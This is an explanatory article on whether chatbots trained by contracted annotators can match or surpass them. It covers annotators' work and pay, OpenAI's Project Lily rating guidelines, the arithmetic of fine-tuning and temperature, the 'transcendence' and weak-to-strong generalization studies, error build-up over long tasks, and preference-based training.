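# Can AI trained by contracted workers match or surpass human performance?

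## What contracted workers do and how their work trains a model

Companies that build AI chatbots pay large numbers of people to help train the chatbots. These workers write sample answers, hold test conversations with the chatbot, rate its replies, and write the criteria for judging them. Few are employees of the AI company. An outside firm usually recruits them, pays them by the hour or by the task, and often doesn't tell them who the client is. Research papers call them annotators, labellers or raters.

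Whether a model can do a task better than the contracted workers who help train it, and whether it ends up sounding like them, depends on what those workers contribute. Their contribution depends on the stage of the model's development at which they are involved.

### Pretraining, the base model and post-training

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates which text is likely to come next. Training starts with a very large collection of writing, including web pages, books, computer code and forum posts. Software splits the writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more likely.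 It repeats this across the rest of the collection. Engineers call this first stage pretraining.

A model can learn facts from text without anyone marking the text as true or false, because knowing facts improves its predictions. For example, it can give a high probability to "Ouagadougou" after "The capital of Burkina Faso is" only if it has absorbed that fact. What it has learned also helps it predict the last line of a proof or the next line of a program. The millions of people who wrote the text were mostly writing for other purposes, and no AI company hired them.

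Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If someone types "How do I get candle wax out of a carpet?", the model may give a good answer, or it may produce five more household questions, since questions on the web often appear in lists. The model has information about removing wax, but it has not learned to answer questions consistently.

Companies build that habit in post-training, which covers everything they do to the model afterwards. Contracted workers write example answers that the model learns to reproduce. They also choose between competing answers to the same prompt. The company trains a second model to predict those choices and uses its scores to adjust the first. For harder tasks, workers write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer point by point. A company can do without a human marker when software can check the result, such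 as whether a program runs.

Hired writers could not produce enough text for pretraining, the first stage. Meta reported that it pretrained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion English words. Mercor, a firm that recruits professionals to produce training data, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. If each of them wrote 10,000 words every week, they would need about 700 years to produce as much text as Llama 3 was pretrained on.

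Most of what a model can say about tax law comes from pretraining, not from the workers who rate its answers. Their ratings affect which of its possible answers it tends to give. This weakens the argument that a model cannot surpass the people who train it, but does not refute it, because a rater who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may steer the model towards the bad one. Post-training can also add ability. Much professional work, such as an analyst's process for turning a messy spreadsheet into a recommendation, is rarely described in public writing, so an expert's worked example may show the model something it seldom saw in pretraining.

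### The jobs

Katya (a pseudonym), one of the workers in Dzieza's feature, had been a freelance journalist and then a content marketer, and she blamed ChatGPT for the loss of her job. Through Mercor she joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, the questions or instructions that a user might type. For each prompt they wrote an ideal reply, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers referred to the AI company only as "the client".

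The client cancelled the project within days. On her next one, according to 凤凰网, Katya graded conversations between a chatbot and real users instead of writing answers. Many of the users seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Her criteria included whether the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

Other workers chat with AI systems directly. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, describes the work of John, a literature student in Brighton. He worked for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, where he asked AI systems questions and judged whether their responses were correct, concise and suitable. A worker in India had the narrower task of comparing two models' answers to the same prompt.

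Contracted workers also do correction work, which can be close to editing. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* features four freelance journalists. One of them, Khaleda Khan, spent six months at xAI working on its chatbot Grok. She flagged unnatural phrasing, corrected transcripts of speech in many accents, and traced how the model had arrived at an answer when it made up facts. Another, Bettina Blass in Germany, wrote rules for a tool that turns press releases into news articles. She had to spell out a convention every journalist knows, that a news story puts the most important facts first, because the tool did not apply it unprompted. A third, Bisma Farooq in India, mostly anonymised images and detected languages, and she found little journalism in the work.

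Some workers do the chatbot's job themselves. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) profiles Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day annotating pornographic video for a data-labelling company. Afterwards he started a second job as the human behind AI sex bots, switching between personas as an algorithm directed. A summary of his account, *AI "Companion Bots" Actually Run by Exploited Kenyans, Worker Claims*, reports that he earned five cents a message and played three to five personas a day.

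*The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (Asia, 2025), a worker's own testimony, describes an industry "where human emotion becomes data". It is hard to establish whether any company trained a model on Asia's conversations, since this is one man's account and a worker at the far end of a chain of subcontractors has little way to find out. But his account is a reminder that when a chatbot seems human, a person may sometimes be writing its replies.

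### One task in Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, is the fullest recent description of rating work. Cox used leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts to show how OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. He quoted none of the prompts, to protect his sources, so the example here is invented. A user has pasted in an email from her landlord and typed, "is he allowed to do this? please keep this between us".

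A worker picks the task from a dashboard. The user's name does not appear, but a summary of what she has used ChatGPT for sometimes appears above the prompt and may include where she lives. OpenAI runs conversations through a filter that removes personal information, but concedes that the filter misses some.

The worker reads the prompt, then summarises what the user is asking for, in this case whether a rent rise at a month's notice is lawful and perhaps what to write back. The worker then rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT has generated. The summary presumably comes first because a fluent reply can easily persuade a reader that it answers the question, and a worker who has already written the question down can check the replies against it. The ratings run from one to seven, according to Le Fil IA's *OpenAI emploie des centaines de prestataires qui lisent vos conversations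 avec ChatGPT* (2026), a French digest of the coverage.

One of the guides defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". In practice, accuracy seems to get less attention than this suggests. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), relaying 404 Media's findings, reported that Lily reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, though separate teams may do so. They also check whether the reply answers the prompt and watch for condescension, emojis, flattery and "AI-speak". One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules keep changing and often clash. If the report is right, a high Lily score for the landlord reply is much better evidence of its tone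 and relevance than of whether it has the tenancy law right.

A company can use such scores to compare two versions of a model before release or as training material, but a score does not change the model by itself. OpenAI is not the only company that collects them. Constantin (2026) noted in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic also uses human review for users who turn the setting on, and that Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

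In OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors train ChatGPT not to present itself as human, according to documents that Cox saw. Tech Times UK reports that the guidelines allow ChatGPT to write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

The target is therefore prose that a considerate person might write, without claiming to have lived a human life. When a model trained this way fails to pass as human in a test, the failure may reflect its makers' instructions, so it is weak evidence about what the training method could achieve with the opposite instructions. Lily is one project at one company, and a companion service might well want a model that does claim a human life.

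### Who does the work, and what it pays

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on the outsourced workers who had helped remove toxic material from the chatbot's output. Such low-paid work continues. Koebler visited Nairobi in early 2026 and described a workforce that often earns just a few dollars a day. It was large enough that the driver taking him to interview a data labeller was also a data labeller.

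Pay is higher in rich countries but can still be low. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The survey was small and run by organisations that campaign on the issue, so it may overstate how typical these conditions are, but AlgorithmWatch found much the same in Europe. One worker, John, had a rate of $15 an hour, but over three months he did 12 hours of unpaid training on top of 36 paid hours, so he earned about $11.25 an hour. Workers for Outlier in Portugal, the United States and Germany put their effective rates at between $4 and $7 an hour.

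Since then demand has moved towards experts. 凤凰网 traces the shift to the limits of early chatbots, which learned from thousands of workers who wrote what a helpful assistant would say and scored the chatbots' best replies. The resulting models sounded clever but were too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs and a model can improve by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. To create one, AI companies have together paid billions of dollars to professionals who write down in detail what good work in their field looks like. Mercor began in 2023 as a site that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. It switched to supplying professionals after AI developers kept asking for them, and by 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion.

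Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the new recruits include programmers, investment bankers, media producers and journalists, and that pay reaches $150 an hour and more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. Doctors and engineers also take such work. A more typical rate is about $50 an hour, the median in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board that listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026. Lily reviewers reportedly make slightly more.

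Credentials alone do not determine pay. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs shows one platform advertising $300 an hour and another advertising $24 for legal, medical and financial work open to US residents.

These are all advertised rates, and workers earn them only when there are tasks. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026) quotes a worker who asked colleagues how long an evening's batch would last because "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not". Clients are paying specifically for human work, and firms have dismissed workers for having an AI do it.

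Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the workforce. AlgorithmWatch puts the number of people doing AI training like John's in the hundreds of thousands. Outlier says that tens of thousands worked on its platform within a year. The Social Science Research Council in the United States cites a report on Asia that puts the number in India and the Philippines in the millions, but that figure includes workers at outsourcing firms whose work includes content moderation. These totals can't be added together because they measure different things.

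The range of skill among workers matters more than their number when judging whether they set a ceiling on a model's performance. Saying that a model is better than the workers who trained it is a modest claim if they were rating answers outside their field and against a timer, but a strong one if they were specialists writing about their own subject without time pressure. In the US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training.

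### Performance and human-likeness

"As good as a person" can refer to task performance, meaning how correct, complete and useful the work is, or to human-likeness, meaning how hard it is to tell the output from a person's.

Suppose someone types, "sourdough starter went flat after 5 days, bin it?" One reply arrives in two seconds. It explains that bacteria often cause an early burst of bubbles that then dies down, and that the yeast may need another week to establish itself. It also gives a feeding ratio by weight, a suitable temperature range and a day-by-day table. A baker would rate this reply highly, but hardly anyone would believe a friend had typed it. Another reply reads, "oh no mine did that!! chucked it and got some off the bakery in the end tbh". This one would pass for a person almost anywhere, but it is bad advice because the starter is probably fine.

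Researchers measure a model's performance and its human-likeness in different ways. For performance, they compare answers with a known solution, run the code, or ask experts to grade the work without knowing who did it. For human-likeness, they ask judges to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text, or they look for statistical differences between human and machine writing. A change to a model can affect one measure without affecting the other. For example, if ChatGPT opened a recipe with "as a chef, I like to...", some readers would find it more human without the recipe being any better.

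Being useful to the user sometimes conflicts with passing for a human. The first sourdough reply is useful partly because it is fast and complete, but both qualities also reveal that a model wrote it. To pass for the friend, a model would have to answer more slowly and leave out most of what it could have told her about yeast.

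## Learning from answers that workers write

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, such as the replies Katya wrote for her first project. There is a proof that a model trained this way can at best match the people it copies, but it holds only under conditions that real training and use often break. One of those conditions can be broken by changing a single setting.

### Copying an answer token by token

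Suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil at sea level, in Celsius?" and a worker has answered "100 degrees". The training software gives the model the prompt and records the probability that the model assigns to "100" as the next token. It then adds "100" to the text and records the probability of "degrees". It combines the two into one number, the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the worker's answer:

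loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the worker's first token, p₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on. If the model gave "100" a probability of 50% and "degrees" a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.92. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. If the probabilities rise to 90% and 95%, the loss falls to 0.16. It would reach zero only if the model were certain of the worker's exact words. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to train models that repair software.

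Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of answers written for the purpose, and it usually counts only the tokens of the answer. The loss doesn't measure whether the answer is right. If the worker had written "90 degrees", training would have pushed the model towards 90 just as strongly.

Workers often disagree, and training discourages the model from favouring the right answer more strongly than they did. Suppose a company asks many workers whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 60% correctly answer no while 40% answer yes. The average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives "no" a probability of exactly 60%. A model that gave it 90% would be right more often, but its average loss would rise to 0.98 because every "yes" in the data would add a large penalty.

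### The ceiling on a perfect imitator

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) turns the intuition about copying into a short proof. In the proof, an expert is anyone whose work goes into the training data, however skilled. Each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and each answer earns a reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The proof assumes that the model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern, so it reaches the lowest possible loss. The probability it gives each answer is then the average of the experts' probabilities for that answer.

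Drawing an answer from such a model amounts to picking one of the experts at random and asking them. If R₁ is the average reward of the first expert, R₂ that of the second, and so on up to Rₖ, then:

model's expected reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

The model's accuracy is the average of the workers' accuracies, so it cannot be higher than the best worker's. If three workers are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time.

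This ceiling is lower than the one usually stated, because the model equals the best expert only if all the experts are equally good. Otherwise it performs like a typical member of the group. This also gives AI companies a reason to pay for expert writers, since replacing a weak writer with a strong one raises the group's average.

Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model scores higher than its best expert. They prove that this can't happen if the model copies its experts perfectly, it draws its answers from the learned probabilities without adjusting them, and every expert was equally likely to answer any given question. A company can drop any of these conditions, most easily the one about how the model draws its answers.

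### Turning copying into voting

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. It affects the model only when it writes and is not part of the loss. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature increases large probabilities at the expense of small ones.

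In the Sydney example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities. The right answer's 0.6 becomes 0.36 and the wrong answer's 0.4 becomes 0.16, so the model gives the right answer 0.36/0.52, or about 69%, of the time. A temperature of 0.2 raises the original probabilities to the fifth power, and the model is right about 88% of the time, although the workers it copied were right only 60% of the time.

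How much the model gains depends on how the workers' mistakes are spread. The table shows the chance of a right answer in three cases: when a minority of workers are mistaken and all give the same wrong answer, when the mistaken workers are split among four wrong answers (as they might be if asked for the capital of Australia), and when most workers share a misconception.

| Temperature | 60% right, 40% share one error | 60% right, four errors at 10% each | 40% right, 60% share one error |
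|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.9% | 2% |

In the last column, the same arithmetic makes the model less reliable than a worker picked at random. If 60% of workers believe that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, a model at a temperature of 0.1 will repeat the mistake 98% of the time.

A temperature near zero works like a vote among the experts, in which the most common answer wins. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the winner of this vote is better on average than the best expert. An answer can win without a majority. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and one of five specialists knows the right one while the other four guess. The right answer gets an average probability of 28% and each wrong answer gets 8%.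 At a temperature of 0.2, the model is right about 98% of the time.

A model can surpass a worker in this way even when that worker writes all the answers. If the worker knows the material but makes random mistakes on a third of the questions, the mistakes are spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer remains the most probable. The model learns to give the answers the worker would have given without the mistakes.

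The vote is cruder with ordinary prose because temperature acts on tokens, not ideas. Suppose 60% of workers give the right advice, but in three equally common wordings that begin with different words, while the other 40% give the wrong advice in identical words. The wrong answer then has the most common opening, and at a temperature of 0.2 the model gives the right advice only about 9% of the time. Lowering the temperature also removes the variety that a group of people would show, which makes the model less human-like but doesn't matter to someone who wants a correct answer.

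### The chess experiment

To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on chess. They used about a billion games people played on Lichess, a free chess site, between January and October 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500. Lichess gives new players a rating of 1500, so none of these groups was strong.

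The models read each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character without seeing a board or being told the rules. The researchers then had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, clearly above any player they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best players in its data.

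The gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 model's average chance of winning only from 37.8% to just under 40%, but in some positions it raised it by more than 5 percentage points. This fits the idea of voting. A weak player often plays sensibly for a while and then makes one terrible move, but different players make different terrible moves, so the vote removes them.

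Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest group of players produced no transcendence because their errors are less random. On this account, a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player falls short of a 2000 player by missing things that others at the 1500 level also miss. In support of this, they found that players' choices in the same position varied less in the data for the 1500 model than in the data for the other two. That comparison covers only common positions, which are mostly openings and endgames, and three models are few to build an explanation on. If the explanation is right, voting helps most when the workers are mediocre and little when they are already good.

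The experiment used real human games, which makes it better evidence than a simulation. But chess has a short list of legal moves and an undisputed winner, and most of what contracted workers write has neither. Zhang and colleagues also tested several ordinary language models on reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, and the models scored higher at lower temperatures. This shows that low temperature can help with language too, but it doesn't show transcendence, because nobody compared the models with the people who had written their training text. The researchers also caution that removing errors gives no evidence that a model could find a solution that a human expert could not.

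### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is only one way for a model to combine people's answers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. It also tests what each requires of the training data.

They made synthetic data by taking a real network of facts about people, places and occupations and replacing the names with invented ones, so that no model could have seen the facts in pretraining. They then simulated experts who each knew some facts and held false beliefs about others, and had each expert generate short paragraphs. They trained a model on these paragraphs and then had it complete sentences about the invented world.

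Denoising is the voting already described, and it requires the experts' errors to be independent. An answer that only 20% of the experts give can still win the vote easily if the others give many different wrong answers. With 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model at a temperature of zero answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

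Contracted workers may meet this requirement less well than simulated ones, because they follow the same instruction guide and may look things up on the same websites. The problem is worse when workers have an AI write their answers. If fifty workers paste in answers from one chatbot, each of its mistakes is counted as fifty votes.

Selection works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of law questions and 30% of cooking questions correctly, and a cook does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of questions on each subject, each scores 60%. If each writes half the answers on both subjects, a model that copies them also scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 90% of the law answers and the cook writes 90% of the cooking answers, the model scores 84% on both subjects, without any change in temperature. The proof of the ceiling does not apply because the two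 are no longer equally likely to answer each question.

Abreu and colleagues' condition for two experts is that, on average over the test, whichever expert is better on a question must also be more likely to have written about it. In their simulation, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects. Selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception that would make a vote give the wrong answer, because people who hold the misconception seldom write about the subject.

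The model in the example is better than the lawyer across both subjects but still worse at law. Selection explains how a chatbot can have a wider range than any person, but selection alone does not make it better than specialists in their own fields. Selection also depends on companies assigning tasks to people with adequate training for them, and most workers in the US survey said they were regularly given tasks without such training.

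Generalisation is the most ambitious of the three, because here no expert knows the answer. One expert might know which town a composer was born in, and another might know which river runs through that town, but neither can say which river runs through the composer's birthplace. A model trained on both experts' answers could in principle work it out if it has learned to combine facts, not just store them.

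Learning to do this required examples of joining two facts. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on two-step questions that a single expert could answer, then tested it on two-step questions that needed two experts. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples and reached 34% with all 80,000. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored about 20%. Adding varied phrasings of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, naming the town before the river, accuracy exceeded 60%. Because some expert knows each half of the question, writing the step down turns the problem into one of selection.

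These tests used GPT-2, from 2019, and a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. Both are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a modern chatbot can combine. The conditions on the data are more likely to apply to larger models, because they follow from how imitation works, not from model size.

### Predicting people and being one

In the simulated world, the model learned about the questions only from the experts it copied. A commercial chatbot has already learned to predict trillions of tokens before fine-tuning, which may have required more skill than the writers had. Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on AI risk, made this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a short post about the family of models behind ChatGPT.

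One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the page only had to multiply. A model that predicts the page from left to right has to factor each product, because the product comes first, and factoring is far harder for large numbers. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model that predicts their next sentence has to predict the outcome. Other text took its writer days to revise, and the model has to predict it one token at a time, as though it were improvised.

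Yudkowsky applies the point to mistakes as well. To predict which error a particular person will make, an observer may need to understand both the subject and the person. An observer who then imitates that person will reproduce the errors, but is not necessarily as prone to them.

Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with the proof by Zhang and colleagues, because the proof is about what a perfect predictor writes and his argument is about what it would have to know. A perfect predictor of weak chess players might recognise the best move in a position and still blunder, because the players in its data would have blundered there. One way to get the model to use what it knows is to label the examples by quality. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Decision Transformer, whose users could ask for a higher score than any in the training data and get a better performance than any it had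 seen.

Yudkowsky went further and called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Several people who accepted his conclusion disputed this step in the replies. One objection was that a task has no fixed difficulty until someone says how well it must be done. Predicting text almost perfectly is harder than living a human life at an average standard, but living a human life has no upper limit either, since more capable people do it better. A later reviewer of the post thought Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to a narrower claim, that being human is not enough to do the models' task. The reviewer also thought the question was losing practical importance, because companies no longer train chatbots only to predict human text.

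The narrower claim is sound, and it refutes the idea that human-written data must cap a model at human ability. It is not evidence that any particular model has passed that level, because a training task can reward an ability that the model never acquires. In Yudkowsky's own example, the task rewards factoring large numbers, which he did not expect the model to do.

### When the supervisor knows less than the model

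Even if a pretrained model has more ability than its teachers, their flawed examples may not bring that ability out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people could supervise future models that outperform them. No such models were available, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model as its student.

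They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels, errors included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

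If the supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, then training on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 60% and recover none of it.

Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student. When predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

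Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the labels do not need to teach the student the task, because a large pretrained model can already tell a favourable film review from a hostile one, among thousands of other distinctions. If most of the labels are right, they are enough to indicate which distinction the trainer wants, and the student can then apply it better than the supervisor did. In the same way, a worker of ordinary ability could bring out an expert answer that the model had absorbed from a textbook.

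However, with unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels exactly would reproduce all of its supervisor's mistakes and recover none of the gap. In the experiments, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose at first, then began to fall before they had gone through the data once, as they learned the supervisors' errors. Even so, larger students copied those errors less than smaller students did.

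A theoretical analysis by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tied the student's improvement over its supervisor to its misfit, the amount by which it fails to match the supervisor's labels. The student gains by departing from the labels where they are wrong. Burns and colleagues had already encouraged such departures by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where the labels contradict them. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it did not help on every task.

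More recent work supports the idea that the extra ability comes from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used copies of two models, Pythia and OLMo, that the developers had saved at hundreds of points during pretraining. They trained each copy on labels from a smaller model and tested how well it judged whether chatbot answers were helpful or harmless. The earliest copies did worse than the smaller model. Later copies did better than it, but then their scores levelled off and fluctuated, which the researchers attribute to errors in the labels.

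In this test the pretrained model stayed fixed, and training adjusted only a simple final layer that reads a verdict from the model's internal state. The student could therefore use only what the model had learned in pretraining. This is good evidence that the student's ability came from pretraining, though the test covered just two kinds of judgement and models of about seven billion parameters. Yao and colleagues also explain mathematically, in a much simplified setting with artificial data, why a student should improve quickly and then stall at a level that depends on its supervisor's bias.

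All of these supervisors were small models, and people may be worse supervisors in one respect. Burns and colleagues point out that a large model may have no ready-made way to represent a smaller model's odd mistakes, but it has read a great deal of text containing human mistakes. It may therefore learn a worker's misconceptions easily. They also warn that their student models had seen human-level work on these tasks during pretraining, which might make the result look better than it would for abilities beyond any human's. This warning matters less here, because chatbots also pretrain on the writing of people who know more than the average contracted worker.

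### Errors that build up over a long task

Most of these results concern single answers. In a long task, a model's own output becomes part of the situation it faces next, and this can make a model trained to imitate people perform much worse than they do.

Suppose a programmer records how she fixes a hundred bugs. She nearly always opens the right file early on, so her recordings contain little about what to do after opening the wrong one. A model trained on them will sometimes open the wrong file and end up in a situation its training barely covered. It is more likely to make a second mistake there, which takes it further from anything she demonstrated. Researchers call this covariate shift.

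Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. For example, a model that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers will average about half a mistake on a task of 10 steps and about 37 on a task of 100 steps, some 70 times as many for a task ten times as long. If it could recover immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Ross and Bagnell tested two remedies on two video games, a kart-racing game and a version of Mario Bros. In both remedies, the expert controls the game at first and the learner gradually takes over, so the learner trains on situations it has helped to create.

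Language models have a related weakness. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but in one comparison of models with up to 32 billion parameters, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The team then edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors, and the more errors a model saw, the more it made. The researchers suggest this happens because models are trained to predict text. A page with several wrong sums probably has more to come, so a model that continues it convincingly will add some.

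Making the models larger did not fix this. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect. The best of them in September 2025, GPT-5, could complete more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single turn. Adding numbers from a list is an artificial task, chosen because it needs no planning or knowledge, but models also have difficulty recovering from mistakes in ordinary use. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover.

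Sinha and colleagues point out that a gain in accuracy too small to notice on a test of short questions can multiply the length of the tasks a model can finish. If a model gets each step right with probability p and one error spoils the task, it completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps.

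*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift in models that repair real software. Models trained on an expert's recorded sessions moved further from the expert's typical situations as a task went on. To correct this, the researchers let the student model begin a task, had a stronger expert model take over partway through, and trained the student on the expert's part of the session. In one case the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert took over, found it and fixed it. The method raised the share of problems solved by 14% for a smaller model and 13% for a larger one, compared with training on sessions the expert handled from the start.

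Li and colleagues mixed the two models more finely, choosing at random at each turn whether the student or the expert would act, and recording what the expert would have done in either case. A small model solved 11.2% of a standard set of software problems before training, 22.9% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and 27.3% after training on the mixed sessions. Both methods used the same expert, so the difference suggests that it matters where the expert's examples begin.

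This is a reason for a company to have some of its contracted workers correct the model partway through its own attempts, instead of only writing ideal answers from scratch. In both studies, however, the expert was another AI model that could take over thousands of sessions at little cost. A person would have to read the model's 29 failed turns before knowing what to do next, and the company would have to pay for that time.

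## Learning from workers' choices between answers

When workers choose between a model's answers instead of writing their own, the usual way to train the model on their choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike a model that copies workers' answers, a model trained with RLHF can learn to give answers that none of them could write. Its performance is limited instead by how well workers can tell a good answer from a bad one.

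### Picking the better of two

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to some kind of question are good. Software draws two answers at random and a worker picks one. Both are good 4% of the time and both are bad 64% of the time, so the worker's choice matters only in the other 32% of cases, when there is one of each. If the worker picks the good answer in 75% of these mixed pairs, the share of good answers among the picks is:

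4% + 0.75 × 32% = 28%

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the worker could write a good answer. If the company trains the model to produce answers like the ones the worker picked, then repeats the process with the improved model, the share of good answers rises to 38%, and a third round raises it to 50%. A worker who guesses leaves the share at 20%, and one who picks the bad answer in 60% of mixed pairs lowers it to about 17% after one round.

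*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the standard reason for collecting choices, which is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Most people can recognize a funny joke but can't write one, and checking a completed sudoku is faster than solving it. But judging is not always easier. An answer about two medicines reads just as well if it leaves out a dangerous interaction between them. A worker will notice the omission only if they know about the interaction, and they would need the same knowledge to write the answer.

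### How a choice becomes a score

A model may write millions of answers during training, too many for workers to check each one. So the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers workers would choose.

Suppose the prompt is "My boiler keeps losing pressure, what do I do?" Answer A explains how to look for a leak and when to call an engineer. Answer B says to keep topping up the water. A worker picks A. This records which answer won but not by how much, and the reward model has to give each answer a number. The link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

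chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, workers prefer each one 50% of the time. They prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change these percentages, and a score on its own has no meaning.

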